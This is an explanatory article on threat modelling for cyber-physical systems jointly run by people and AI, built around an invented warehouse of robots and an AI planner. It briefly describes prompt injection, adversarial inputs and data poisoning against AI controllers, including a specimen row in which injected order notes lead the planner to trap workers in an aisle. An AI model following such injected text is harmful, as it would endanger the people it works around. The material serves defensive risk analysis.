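# Threat modelling for cyber-physical systems run jointly by people and AI

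## Systems made of people, software and machines

Threat modelling means working out in advance how an adversary could make a system do harm, and what the system's owners will do about it. Security engineers developed most of its methods to protect data in information systems. Power plants, hospitals, warehouses and drone fleets also need threat modelling, but there human operators and AI software jointly run machines that can injure people. Threat modelling often produces a threat matrix, a table that classifies threats by attributes such as the stage of an attack, the part of the system it targets or the damage it would do.

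A cyber-physical system is one in which software senses and acts on physical processes. *Security Modelling for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Huang, Poskitt and Shar, 2024) describes it as a "system of systems" that joins computers, communication networks and physical processes. *Threat Modeling for Cyber-Physical System-of-Systems* (Shevchenko, Frye and Woody, 2018) gives rail networks, power plants and air defences as examples, and adds that such systems have both human operators and partly autonomous parts. Operational technology (OT) is a narrower term for the controllers, sensors and actuators that run physical processes in industry and infrastructure. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, counts building ventilation and badge-operated doors as OT along with factory equipment.

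The word "cybernetic" is older than either. In *Cybernetics*, first published in 1948, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1961) recounts how he and his colleagues formed the name from the Greek for steersman. They wanted one word for the study of control and communication in machines and animals. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system compares the motion it should make with the motion it has made and uses the difference as its next input. In a ship's steering engine, friction that holds the tiller back widens the gap between tiller and wheel, which lets in more steam to push the tiller harder. Picking up a pencil works similarly, because the nervous system continually receives information about how far the hand still has to go.

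Wiener came to cybernetics through wartime work on anti-aircraft guns. A human gun-pointer was usually part of the aiming system, so the designers had to describe him mathematically along with the machinery. A cybernetic system steers itself by feedback, whether the steering is done by a person, a program or both. Wiener also described how a rudder overshoots in one direction and then the other when corrections are too abrupt and arrive late, and how the mechanism can swing until it breaks down. An adversary who can only delay a signal may therefore be able to wreck a machine even if all its parts work.

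### Once round the control loop

Nancy Leveson and John Thomas lay out the generic control loop in the *STPA Handbook* (2018), a manual for a method of hazard analysis called System-Theoretic Process Analysis. One of their examples is an airliner braking on a runway, and the loop runs like this:

1. The controller chooses the next action. On the airliner, one controller is an electronic unit that can pulse the brakes.
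2. It chooses on the basis of its process model, which is its picture of the state of the thing it controls. What matters to the brake unit is whether the aircraft is skidding.
3. An actuator turns the command into a physical change. Here the hydraulics press or release the brakes.
4. The physical process responds: the wheels slow down, or they slide.
5. Sensors measure the wheel speeds and report them to the controller, which updates its process model and chooses again.

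NIST puts the time for one circuit at anything from milliseconds to minutes, depending on the process.

A controller can be a person or a program. The flight crew decide when to brake, monitor the brake unit, and switch it off and brake manually if it malfunctions. Their process model is a mental model, and they follow operating procedures where a program would run an algorithm. The brake unit controls the brakes and is itself controlled by the crew.

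An AI model can also act as the controller. Programmers write the rules of a conventional controller, whereas a machine-learning model derives its rules from data. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency issued with eight other agencies, reports that some modern industrial controllers already run small pre-trained models for jobs such as balancing loads or keeping a process in a known safe state. It describes large language models as used mostly in business networks, away from the machinery, and advises that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

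A controller's actions, whether it is a person or a machine, can only be as good as its process model. *STPA intro* (Thomas, 2020) illustrates this with the crash of a Learjet 60 in South Carolina in September 2008. A tyre burst during takeoff and damaged sensors on the landing gear, so the process model in the aircraft's computer wrongly had the jet already flying. When the pilots commanded reverse thrust to stop, the computer ignored the command and increased thrust instead. Thomas cautions that the accident had many causes, but the control system "operated exactly as designed". The accident was not an attack, but an adversary who could feed the computer the same false readings would have had the same effect without altering its software.

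### Approving, supervising and sharing

A person can work with a software controller in two ways. She can approve each action the software proposes before it happens, or she can supervise the software as it acts by itself and intervene if necessary. The phrase "human in the loop" doesn't distinguish between these arrangements. CISA applies it to both, and NIST uses it for a simpler one, in which a person reads sensor values at a monitoring station and sends someone to look at a forced door.

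CISA's guidance separates passive AI, which makes recommendations, from active AI, which directly influences control. Recommendations can go through a plant's existing procedure for approving changes. Active AI calls for more caution because a problem can escalate before operators know of it, so the guidance suggests adding points where a safety threshold or a reading from a separate sensor prompts a person to intervene.

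Requiring a person to approve every action is probably safer for slow processes. But some processes run too fast or too regularly for people to keep up, as NIST points out, and automatic control may be the only option for these. Having fewer operators per machine also increases the need for automation. According to the MIT thesis *STPA Hazard Analysis of Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerials Systems* (2022), drone operations are moving from several operators per aircraft to one operator supervising several aircraft. One person cannot fly them all by hand, so automation handles the low-level flying.

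When a person and a program both give commands to one process, they have to coordinate how they share it. In the tightest form of coordination, they share a single input. *Simultaneous Achievement of Driver Assistance and Skill Development in Shared and Cooperative Controls* (2019) reserves the term "shared control" for such cases, as when a driver and an assistance system turn the same steering wheel. In looser forms, each controller has its own inputs and no authority over the others, and they interact only through the process they all affect. Johnson (2017), in *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*, argues that when decision-makers depend on one another, safety comes partly from how they coordinate, and that the leading methods of safety analysis offered little guidance on examining this. *Defining collaborative control interactions using systems theory* (Kopeikin,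 Leveson and Neogi, 2023) describes how human teams coordinate by settling roles, handing authority back and forth and keeping a common picture of the situation. Engineers want machines to work with people in this way, but in 2023 few such systems were in use in safety-critical fields.

### An invented example: the warehouse aisle

In this invented example, people and mobile robots share a warehouse aisle between two rows of racks. The robots carry stock, and people sometimes have to go in, for example to pick up a fallen box or repair a shelf. An AI planner assigns every robot its route and so determines which robots enter the aisle and when. A human floor supervisor opens aisles to people and can stop the robots. When she opens an aisle, the planner receives a message and should then send robots another way. Each robot also has obstacle sensors and a simple onboard program that brakes the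 robot if something is in its path, whatever route the planner has assigned.

The planner, the supervisor and the onboard program are all controllers of the same process, movement through the aisle, but their process models differ. The planner's is a map with the position of each robot and the status of each aisle. The supervisor forms hers from a screen and from what she can see across the floor. The onboard program's covers only the stretch of floor directly ahead of the robot. The supervisor oversees the planner without approving each route, but she decides whether to let people into an aisle.

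### The vocabulary of threats

A threat is anything that could harm the system. *Threat Modeling of Cyber-Physical Systems in Practice* (Jamil, ben Othmane and Valani, 2021) starts from a definition in which harm means destroyed, disclosed or altered data, or denied service, but acknowledges that this definition falls short. Attacks such as Stuxnet and Triton, two pieces of malware directed at industrial plants, often aimed to make the target do something its designers had never planned. In the warehouse, "an intruder causes a robot to enter an aisle where someone is working" is a threat even if no record leaks.

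A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat could exploit. The planner would have one if it accepted messages about aisle status without checking who sent them. Risk combines how likely a harmful event is with how bad its consequences would be, so the same vulnerability carries more risk in a robot that moves pallets than in one that moves envelopes.

The attack surface is every point at which an adversary can influence the system. In the warehouse, these points include the wireless network, the company that supplies the planner, the supervisor's screen and the supervisor herself. Disconnecting a system from outside networks shrinks the surface by less than owners tend to assume. Huang and colleagues describe a six-month intrusion, adapted from the professional experience of one of them, in which an engineer's USB stick carried malware into an isolated control network.

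To find these points, analysts usually draw a data flow diagram, with boxes for the parts of the system and the people who use it, and arrows for the data and commands that pass between them. Seven of the twelve threat-modelling methods that Shevchenko and colleagues compared use such diagrams, including STRIDE, a widely used checklist of threat types. The analysts then mark trust boundaries, which are lines where data or commands pass between parts that the owners trust to different degrees. One boundary runs between the planner and the robot's onboard program, because the brakes have to work even when the planner's instructions are wrong. Arrows that cross a boundary are a good place to start looking for threats.

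AI controllers are vulnerable to all the usual attacks on software, as CISA stresses, and to some others. In prompt injection, an adversary hides instructions in material an AI model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model misclassifies it. Data poisoning happens earlier, when an adversary corrupts the data a model learns from, so the model is already faulty when it enters service.

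### What differs from office computing

Office security has three goals: confidentiality (keeping information from people who should not have it), integrity (preventing improper changes to it) and availability (having it there when somebody needs it). Cyber-physical systems add safety, which covers death and injury as well as damage to equipment and the environment. NIST ranks integrity and availability ahead of confidentiality for OT and treats safety as an overriding priority. Practitioners also seem to put confidentiality behind integrity and availability. Of the eleven security experts Jamil and colleagues interviewed, six raised integrity, six availability and only one confidentiality. The sample is small, but one expert gave a reason that applies well beyond it. In a control system, "the data is the control message", so changing the data changes what the machine does.

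The harm may also be irreversible. Office security works fairly well by accepting that some attacks will succeed and relying on quick recovery, such as restoring deleted files from a backup. That approach is less suitable when an attack can cause permanent injury, such as a crushed hand.

Unlike an e-mail, a braking command may be worthless if it arrives late, so an attacker can do harm just by delaying it. The usual fixes are also harder to apply. According to NIST, restarting a component is often not acceptable in a running plant, and operators may have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead. Software updates need thorough testing before installation. The equipment commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computers, so known weaknesses can stay open for a long time.

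Security measures can cause harm. NIST's rule is that "any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable", and it warns that access controls should not hamper people's interaction with the machines. For example, a screen lock that activates after five idle minutes is sensible in a payroll office but would be a hazard on the console the warehouse supervisor uses to stop the robots.

### The four steps of threat modelling

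One expert whom Jamil and colleagues interviewed works in four steps, and most methods elaborate on similar ones. The first is to understand the system. For the warehouse, the team would draw the data flow diagram, mark the trust boundaries and write down which controller can command what. The second is to identify weaknesses, such as the unchecked status message. The third is to work out which attacks could use each weakness and what would prevent or limit them. For example, the planner might accept status messages only from the supervisor's console, and the onboard brakes might work without the network. The fourth is to prioritise the threats, since no team can deal with all of them at once.

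That expert had a software background. In the interviews, people with an information-technology background mostly looked for threats to data, while those from control engineering asked how somebody might gain malicious control of a physical component. Some of the control engineers also analysed how the machinery fails. A team modelling the warehouse needs both approaches in the second step, or it may protect every message without considering what a robot does when a wheel sensor gives a wrong reading.

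Teams also have to repeat the steps. Huang and colleagues found that teams usually model threats early in a system's development, when they are unlikely to anticipate techniques that attackers will adopt years later. They want teams to combine this with what they call attack modelling, the study of what attackers do once a system is in operation. Changes made by the system's owner matter as much. If the warehouse later lets its planner open aisles without the supervisor, the old diagram is wrong, and the team has to go back to the first step.

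## What a threat matrix states and how its entries are scored

After working through the four steps, a team usually records the result in a table. Engineers call at least four kinds of table a "threat matrix" or "risk matrix", and a cell means something different in each.

MITRE ATT&CK, a widely accepted catalogue of what attackers do, has a column for each of 14 tactics. A tactic is an objective, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords, and its column lists techniques for achieving it. A cell means that attackers can use that technique for that objective, but it doesn't show whether they could do so in any particular warehouse. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker may take the tactics in a different order from the columns, repeat some and skip others.

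A list of scenarios has one row per threat and one column per attribute. Murray and colleagues drew up such a list for attackers who use AI, with columns for the actor, the target and the vector (the route of the attack). In one of its nine rows, a highly capable attacker crosses from the office network of a small infrastructure facility into its operational technology and sabotages it. The entry in the vector column means that the attack takes this route. Murray and colleagues produced the rows by combining categories of actor, target and vector, then dropping combinations that were unrealistic, nearly identical to others or unlikely to gain much from AI, so an attack missing from the list may still be possible.

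In a grid of attacker capability, each row is a class of adversary and each column is a resource, such as time or expertise. Each cell is a claim about roughly how much of that resource adversaries in that class have.

Each cell in a grid of likelihood against severity holds a priority, often shown as a colour, and the grid contains no threats until somebody adds them. A red cell means that the owners will treat any threat of that likelihood and severity as urgent. A red cell is therefore a policy, which may be unwise but cannot be false, unlike an entry in a catalogue, which evidence could disprove.

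### A list of threats with labels attached

Crossman, Plummer and colleagues (2025) give a formal definition in *Auspex*, which describes an AI tool for drafting threat models at the bank JPMorgan Chase. For a system S, they start with a threat list TS = [t₁, t₂, …, tₙ], in which each t is a short description of something that could go wrong. They then take functions f₁ to fₖ, each of which gives every threat a label. The threat matrix is the list joined to its labels:

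TM = [TS, f₁(TS), …, fₖ(TS)]

One of their functions assigns each threat to confidentiality, integrity or availability. Another assigns it to one of the six STRIDE types: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The second and third columns below show the results of these functions for two threats to the invented warehouse.

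| Threat | Security goal | STRIDE type | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| t₁: an intruder sends the planner a false message that a worker has left the aisle | Integrity | Spoofing | A robot enters an occupied aisle |
| t₂: an intruder overloads the wireless network and the supervisor's stop command arrives late | Availability | Denial of service | A robot keeps moving after the command to stop |

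The last column is an addition. The other two functions come from office security and don't record whether anybody gets hurt, so they would give a forged invoice the same labels as t₁. The definition makes this easy to fix, because adding a function adds a column. Crossman and colleagues also allow a function to return several labels, so t₁ could count as tampering as well as spoofing.

The definition shows how the four kinds of table are related. A catalogue or a capability grid supplies the values a labelling function can return. A likelihood-severity grid is a rule for computing a priority column from two columns the team has already filled in. The definition allows each label to belong to only a single row, and this limitation matters for machinery. If two threats are dangerous only in combination, the team has to notice this and give the combination its own row.

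### Sandia's scale of adversaries

A team needs a scale to describe how capable an attacker would have to be. *Categorizing Threat* (Duggan, Thomas and colleagues, 2007) sets one out for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Much of the detailed information about the most capable adversaries was secret, so it could not be shared with the utilities that had to build the defences. With a shared scale, an intelligence agency can warn a utility to expect a level 3 adversary without naming anyone. *Categorizing Threat* uses "threat" to mean the adversary, not what the adversary might do.

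The Generic Threat Matrix describes eight levels of adversary by two families of attributes, commitment and resources. Commitment covers intensity (what the adversary will risk), stealth, and the time it can spend preparing. Resources cover technical personnel, knowledge, and access (the ability to get one of its own people inside a restricted system).

| Level | Intensity | Stealth | Time | Technical personnel | Cyber knowledge | Kinetic knowledge | Access |
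|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | High | Years to decades | Hundreds | High | High | High |
| 2 | High | High | Years to decades | Tens of tens | Medium | High | Medium |
| 3 | High | High | Months to years | Tens of tens | High | Medium | Medium |
| 4 | Medium | High | Weeks to months | Tens | High | Medium | Medium |
| 5 | High | Medium | Weeks to months | Tens | Medium | Medium | Medium |
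| 6 | Medium | Medium | Weeks to months | Ones | Medium | Medium | Low |
| 7 | Medium | Medium | Months to years | Tens | Low | Low | Low |
| 8 | Low | Low | Days to weeks | Ones | Low | Low | Low |

The two knowledge columns make the scale useful for cyber-physical systems. *Generic Threat Profiles* (Duggan, 2005) proposed six levels for attacks on computer systems alone. The later matrix separates cyber knowledge, which concerns computers, networks and automated systems, from kinetic knowledge, which concerns physical systems, moving bodies and the forces on them. High knowledge means expertise in theory and practice, plus the ability to run a research programme. Medium means solid practical skill with limited theory, and low means a novice. In the warehouse, one attacker may know how to get into the network, while another may know how far a loaded robot travels after it starts to brake.

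An adversary that matches no row exactly goes into the level with the most similar profile. Duggan and colleagues applied this rule to past events. They put the 2007 denial-of-service attacks on Estonia somewhere in levels 1 to 3, assuming a single organisation was responsible. They placed Joseph Konopka, who led a group that vandalised power substations and communications equipment in the United States, at level 6, and the vandals who shot at transmission towers in Oregon in 2004 at level 7 or 8.

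Duggan and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings rest on professional judgement, and parts of the scheme are inconsistent. They treat the attributes as independent, yet hold that adversaries with more technical personnel will necessarily have more knowledge. In their own table, level 7 has more personnel than level 6 but less knowledge. They also assume that nobody with high cyber knowledge has low kinetic knowledge, which rules out an expert programmer who has never worked with machinery. A warehouse team should expect to meet such people, and would probably do better to use the two knowledge scales without the eight levels.

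Knowledge in this scheme excludes any expertise the adversary finds or buys outside its own organisation, so it leaves out more as software comes to supply expertise. *Cyber Threat Metrics*, a later Sandia report by Mateski, Trevino and colleagues, says that threats are easier to list than to describe, and easier to describe than to measure.

### A specimen matrix for the warehouse

The five rows below are invented, like the warehouse. The knowledge column lists the minimum cyber and kinetic knowledge an attacker would need, in that order, scored on Sandia's scales.

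| Row | Entry point | Controller misled | Physical effect | Attacker knowledge needed | Existing safeguard | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | Aisle-status messages, whose sender the planner does not check | Planner | Robots enter an aisle where somebody is working | Medium / low | Onboard brake | High |
| W2 | Wireless network | Supervisor, who thinks the robots have stopped | Robots keep moving after the stop command | Low / low | Onboard brake | Medium |
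| W3 | Supervisor's screen | Supervisor | She opens an aisle that still has a robot in it | Medium / medium | Her view across the floor; onboard brake | Medium |
| W4 | Maintenance settings of the obstacle sensors | Onboard program | A robot fails to brake for a person | Medium / medium | Planner keeps robots out of open aisles | Low |
| W5 | Order notes containing a prompt injection | Planner | Robots park in a row and block the way out of an aisle | Low / medium | None | Low |

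Each row can be read as a sentence. In W1, an intruder with moderate computing skill forges a status message, the planner's process model then shows the aisle as empty, and robots drive into it while somebody is working there, with only the onboard brake to prevent an injury. The third column, which would be out of place in most office threat models, records whose picture of the warehouse the attack corrupts. In W2 and W3 it is a person's, even though the planner is working perfectly.

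Confidence is how sure the team is of the other entries in the row, not how likely the attack is. W1 gets a high rating because the team tried an unsigned message and the planner accepted it. W4 gets a low rating because the supplier hasn't explained who can change the sensor settings, and W5 gets one because nobody has established whether the planner reads order notes. When the rating is low, the team should find out more before spending money on the threat or dismissing it.

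The safeguard column is most useful when read downwards. The onboard brake protects people in W1, W2 and W3, and W4 is an attack on the brake's sensors. An attacker who succeeded at W4 would therefore make the other three threats more dangerous, which no single cell shows. The brake does not help in W5, where the robots cause harm by standing still.

The example matrix has no likelihood column because the warehouse has no record of attacks from which to estimate likelihood, and the usual way of filling in such a column has serious faults.

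### Scoring likelihood and severity

Most industry guidelines for managing cyber threats rely on likelihood-severity grids, according to *A Bayesian Framework for the Analysis and Optimal Mitigation of Cyber Threats* (Żebrowski, Couce‐Vieira and Mancuso, 2022). Experts rate each threat as low, medium or high on both scales, use the grid to find its priority, and address threats in that order until the budget is spent. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) noted that few researchers had rigorously tested whether such grids improve decisions, and showed mathematically that they can rank threats in the wrong order.

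For example, a team might rate two threats by likelihood and loss, each on a scale from 0 to 1, where a loss of 1 is the worst possible outcome. To make a three-by-three grid, the team divides each scale into three equal bands, numbered 1 to 3. It then multiplies each threat's two band numbers to get a score.

| | Likelihood | Loss | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe threat | 0.32 (band 1) | 0.95 (band 3) | 1 × 3 = 3 | 0.304 |
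| Moderate threat | 0.35 (band 2) | 0.40 (band 2) | 2 × 2 = 4 | 0.14 |

The moderate threat gets the higher score, though its expected loss is less than half that of the severe one. The two likelihoods are almost equal but fall on either side of a band boundary, so the moderate threat's likelihood scores twice as high. But a loss of 0.95 scores only one and a half times as high as a loss of 0.40. The band numbers only rank the bands, so there is no basis for multiplying them. Wolters Kluwer, a publisher and software company, points to the same mistake in the UK Civil Aviation Authority's safety management guidance, where the numbers imply that a "remote/hazardous" risk is exactly twice an "improbable/major" one.

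Cox's other criticisms apply even when the scores aren't multiplied. Typical grids can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10%, partly because very different risks end up in the same cell. Grids do worst when severe events are rare and mild ones common, and can then be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than ranking the threats at random. Safety problems often have this pattern; warehouse robots, for example, will bump into racks far more often than they crush people.

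The inputs are also ambiguous. A robot that hits a person may bruise or kill her, so two careful analysts can assign the same threat different severity levels and reach opposite ratings. The categories are also a poor guide to spending. Better protection for the obstacle sensors would reduce the risks in four rows of the specimen matrix, but a team that sets priorities one row at a time would count the benefit to only one.

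Cox concluded that people should use these grids with caution and explain the judgements built into them. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) identifies 24 problems with the grids and recommends replacing them with fully quantitative methods.

### Attackers who respond to defences

Attackers choose their targets, which creates another difficulty that better numbers would not remove. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) criticised a formula that US agencies used to protect infrastructure against terrorism. The formula multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by the damage it would do. Cox argued that estimating the probability of an attack directly gives ambiguous or mistaken results, because intelligent opponents adapt to what they see. For example, if the warehouse starts checking who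 sends aisle-status messages, an intruder who would have used W1 may turn to the supervisor's screen instead, making W3 more likely even though the screen has not changed.

Ezell and colleagues disagreed, arguing that all probabilities depend on the analyst's current knowledge and that an attack is no different in this respect from an earthquake or an engine failure. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied with counterexamples. In one, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood and the attacker learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them and the bottom two because they may not work, so he carries out the third, which makes the ranking wrong. If he instead chose whichever attack the defender rated most likely to succeed, even a random ranking would prove correct.

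Keeping the ranking secret doesn't solve the problem. In another of their examples, plan A would succeed with probability 0.3 and plan B with probability 0.6, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded and nobody had defended against it. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or spread the budget and cut the deaths from each to 200,000. A conventional analysis predicts plan B, so the defender spends the whole budget on stopping it. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, and tries A if it would not, which has a 40% chance. Defending only against B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, and spreading the budget saves 576,000.

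Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation when the defender cannot know what the attacker will learn. The defender lists the attack probabilities that are consistent with what he knows, and picks the defence whose worst expected loss is smallest. In their example, the attacker can research neither plan, only plan B, or both. Defending only against B leaves 342,000 expected deaths in the worst case, while spreading the budget across both plans leaves at most 144,000. However, if the attacker can research neither plan, spreading the budget raises expected deaths from 60,000 to 120,000.

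These examples are deliberately simple, but they show that attacks and accidents call for different kinds of estimate. How much this matters depends on the attacker. A criminal who sends the same malicious e-mail to thousands of firms has not studied the warehouse, so past frequencies are probably a fair guide to what he will do. They are a much worse guide to what a former employee who knows the building will do. For the second sort of attacker, Cox recommends two-level models, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence before choosing one. McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007), in *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection*, likewise estimate the likelihood of attack in a way that lets adversaries shift their preferences as security spending changes. To use such models, the team must describe what the attacker wants and knows, which most organisations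 can only guess.

### Better-designed grids

The easiest reply to Cox is to keep the grid and design it by the rules he supplied. Eight to Late's blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains these rules for project managers. Any risk in a red cell should be greater than any risk in a green one. A small rise in likelihood and severity should never take a threat from green to red without passing through an intermediate colour. As far as a grid allows, equal risks should have the same colour.

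Under these rules, a red cell can never share an edge with a green one, because a curve joining points of equal risk slopes downwards while the edges of cells are horizontal or vertical. Wherever such a curve crosses the shared edge, some points on the green side carry more risk than some on the red side. Only one colouring of a three-by-three grid satisfies all the rules. In that colouring, every cell with low likelihood or low severity is green, the cell where both are high is red, and the remaining three are yellow.

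With bands at one third and two thirds, no green risk can exceed 0.333 and no red risk can fall below 0.444, so the grid reliably separates green from red. Yellow risks run from 0.111 to 0.667 and overlap both. The severe threat in the earlier example, with an expected loss of 0.304, is rated green, while the moderate threat, at 0.14, is rated yellow. Even the best grid that Cox's rules permit therefore ranks the moderate threat above the severe one. It also rates every low-likelihood threat green, including those that would kill somebody, which makes it poorly suited to a warehouse full of heavy robots.

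Redesigning a grid requires time to write definitions, but no new data. *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards* advises giving each axis a clear order of categories, with headings and descriptions that people can tell apart. In a comment on the Eight to Late post, Glen Alleman reported that his crewed spaceflight programme defined all five levels of each axis in specific engineering terms for each class of risk. Such definitions reduce the ambiguity Cox described.

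Many organisations also use logarithmic bands, in which each category covers likelihoods several times larger than the one before. This helps separate rare events from very rare ones, but readers may not notice that the steps are unequal. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* cites a survey of professional ecologists in which 56% correctly interpreted graphs with logarithmic scales, compared with 93% for linear scales.

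### Ranking by consequence first

Another reply is to rank threats by the harm they could do and consider likelihood later, if at all. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* guidance partly supports this approach, since it describes matrices as useful for highlighting high-consequence issues for more detailed study. The approach also fits NIST's treatment of safety as an overriding priority. Ranking by harm correctly puts the severe threat above the moderate one, and an attacker's change of target doesn't change the order.

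To rank threats by their worst credible outcome, the team must judge that outcome for each row but needs no attack statistics. Because this ranking ignores likelihood, it can lead to serious mistakes. A threat with likelihood 0.01 and loss 0.95 would outrank one with likelihood 0.6 and loss 0.6, even though the first has an expected loss of 0.0095 and the second 0.36. Many rows may also tie for first place. In the specimen matrix, W1 to W4 could all end with a robot crushing a person. The team can use the safeguard column to order them. W4 should probably come first because it disables the protection that the other three rows rely on.

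### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can express that dependence in numbers. It is a diagram of events joined by arrows, in which each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of the events that lead to it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an intruder getting into the warehouse's internal network in a given year is 10%. Once inside, the intruder has a 50% chance of forging a status message (W1) and a 40% chance of altering the sensor settings (W4). From outside, each attack has a 2% chance of success.

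Over the year, W1 then has a probability of 0.068 and W4 a probability of 0.058. A team that treated the rows as unrelated would multiply these and put the chance of both at 0.4%. The network adds up the two ways it can happen:

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0204

The chance of both attacks is about 2%, five times as high, because one break-in can lead to both. Halving the chance of a break-in would almost halve the chance of the combined attack.

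Żebrowski and colleagues apply this method to electricity meters that a utility can disconnect remotely. They start from industry guidelines that score a failure's likelihood by adding ratings on five criteria and its impact by adding ratings on 15. Such sums don't follow the rules of probability, so the scores of two scenarios can't be combined. Żebrowski and colleagues merge the diagrams of two attack scenarios and find shared steps, including obtaining the credentials for the disconnect function. They then add 22 possible security measures and search for the best affordable combinations.

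The search allowed only plans that kept the probability of disconnecting more than 50 megawatts to at most 0.5%. This limit excludes plans that perform well on average but leave a rare catastrophe unaddressed. With a budget of $500,000, the utility had to choose between restricting privileged access and improving its firewall, but with $900,000 it could afford both. Żebrowski and colleagues assumed the costs and many of the probabilities for illustration, so the result demonstrates the method and should not guide a real utility's decisions.

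Filling in a network takes a lot of work. An event with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, and Żebrowski and colleagues warn that a large network may need thousands, more than experts can realistically supply. Experts can shorten the job by specifying which conditions an attack needs together and which are alternatives. Even so, a power-grid operator might need a dedicated project of several person-months. The resulting model also has some of the weaknesses of the scores used to build it.

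Each of Murray and colleagues' nine Bayesian models combines the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. To reduce the number of estimates, they asked experts for a single probability per tactic and assumed that an attack succeeds only if every tactic in its model does. One Bayesian model still took nine experts two rounds of estimates, and language models standing in for experts supplied estimates at larger scale. The human experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. They also express all harm in dollars, which would hide the difference between a crushed hand and a damaged shelf.

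For attacks on AI models, *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) offers a compromise between scores and full networks. The system's owner fills in a questionnaire about one kind of attacker, such as an employee or a customer. Software then matches the answers to the conditions each attack requires and adds success rates from published experiments. The owner needs to know the system but needn't be an expert in attacking AI. The method covers only attacks on the model, so it could inform a row about altered camera images but not W2, where the intruder overloads a wireless network.

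A full network is hard to justify for a site the size of the warehouse. The team already has the information it needs to rank by consequence, and it could then model just the onboard brake and the few events that lead to its failure.

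## Combining existing catalogues of attacks

The rows of the specimen matrix came from thinking about a single warehouse. A team that works only in this way will probably overlook attacks that have already succeeded elsewhere, and the easiest way to find them is to consult published catalogues. MITRE ATT&CK has a matrix for industrial control systems, and MITRE's ATLAS catalogue covers attacks on AI. The security non-profit OWASP publishes one list of risks for applications built on language models and another for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software tools. Each catalogue covers only part of a system like the warehouse, so the team has to combine them.

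### ATT&CK for industrial control systems

ATT&CK has separate matrices for office networks (called Enterprise), mobile phones and industrial control systems. Version 20, released on 13 October 2026, lists 12 tactics, 78 techniques and 26 sub-techniques (more specific versions of techniques) for industrial systems, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). The 14 tactics mentioned earlier come from an older edition of the Enterprise matrix, which now has 15.

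Most of the industrial tactics resemble the stages of an attack on an office network, such as getting in and moving from one computer to another. Two are specific to machinery. Inhibiting response functions means disabling the alarms, interlocks and safety systems that should react to danger. Impairing process control means changing what the machinery does. Row W4 of the specimen matrix, in which an intruder alters the settings of the obstacle sensors, belongs under inhibiting response functions because the change stops the robot from reacting to a person.

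The industrial matrix also describes 18 kinds of asset, 53 mitigations and 106 strategies for detecting attacks. A defender can therefore start from a piece of equipment and look up what attackers might do to it.

The industrial matrix is based on much less evidence than the Enterprise matrix, which covers office networks. MITRE links the industrial matrix to 10 attack campaigns and 14 groups of attackers, compared with 57 campaigns and 178 groups for the Enterprise matrix. An attack's absence from the industrial matrix is therefore only weak evidence that the attack is impractical.

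For the warehouse, the larger gap is in the coverage of AI attacks. Version 20 added techniques that target or use AI, but MITRE put them in the Enterprise matrix. The new industrial techniques cover running malicious code and communicating with compromised machines. A team that read only the industrial matrix would learn how an intruder might send a robot a false command, but not how text in an order note might cause the planner to send one.

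### ATLAS

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) fills much of that gap. Release 2026.07 has 16 tactics, 14 of which have cross-references to their counterparts in ATT&CK. The other two are specific to AI. One of these, AI Model Access, covers the ways an adversary can reach a model, from full knowledge of its internals to "access to the physical environment where data is collected". By this definition, anyone who can walk into the aisle and put an object in front of a robot's camera has some access to the model that interprets its images.

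The second, AI Attack Staging, covers preparation. The adversary might train a stand-in for the target model, test inputs on it, or poison the real one. Some of this work happens offline, on the adversary's own computers, which MITRE notes makes it hard to prevent. Warehouse staff who relied on noticing failed attempts might see none before an attack succeeded.

ATLAS gives each technique two labels that are useful for a matrix. One is its maturity, which can be Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized (used in real attacks). The other is the kind of system it applies to: predictive AI (such as an image classifier), generative AI, agentic AI or an ordinary enterprise network.

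ATLAS largely leaves out people and machinery. It defines its Impact tactic as manipulating, interrupting, eroding confidence in or destroying "your AI systems and data", so a physical injury such as a crushed hand has no obvious place there. All 14 cross-references lead to tactics in the Enterprise matrix rather than the industrial one, so a team that wants to trace an attack from a misleading model input to a robot's movement has to make that connection itself.

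### OWASP's two lists

OWASP (2026) published the current list for language-model applications in August 2026. The list for agents dates from December 2025 and was still the current edition a year later. Below, the language-model risks follow the order in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, and the agent risks follow the order in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025).

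| Place | Language-model applications | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Tool misuse |
| 3 | Excessive agency | Identity and privilege abuse |
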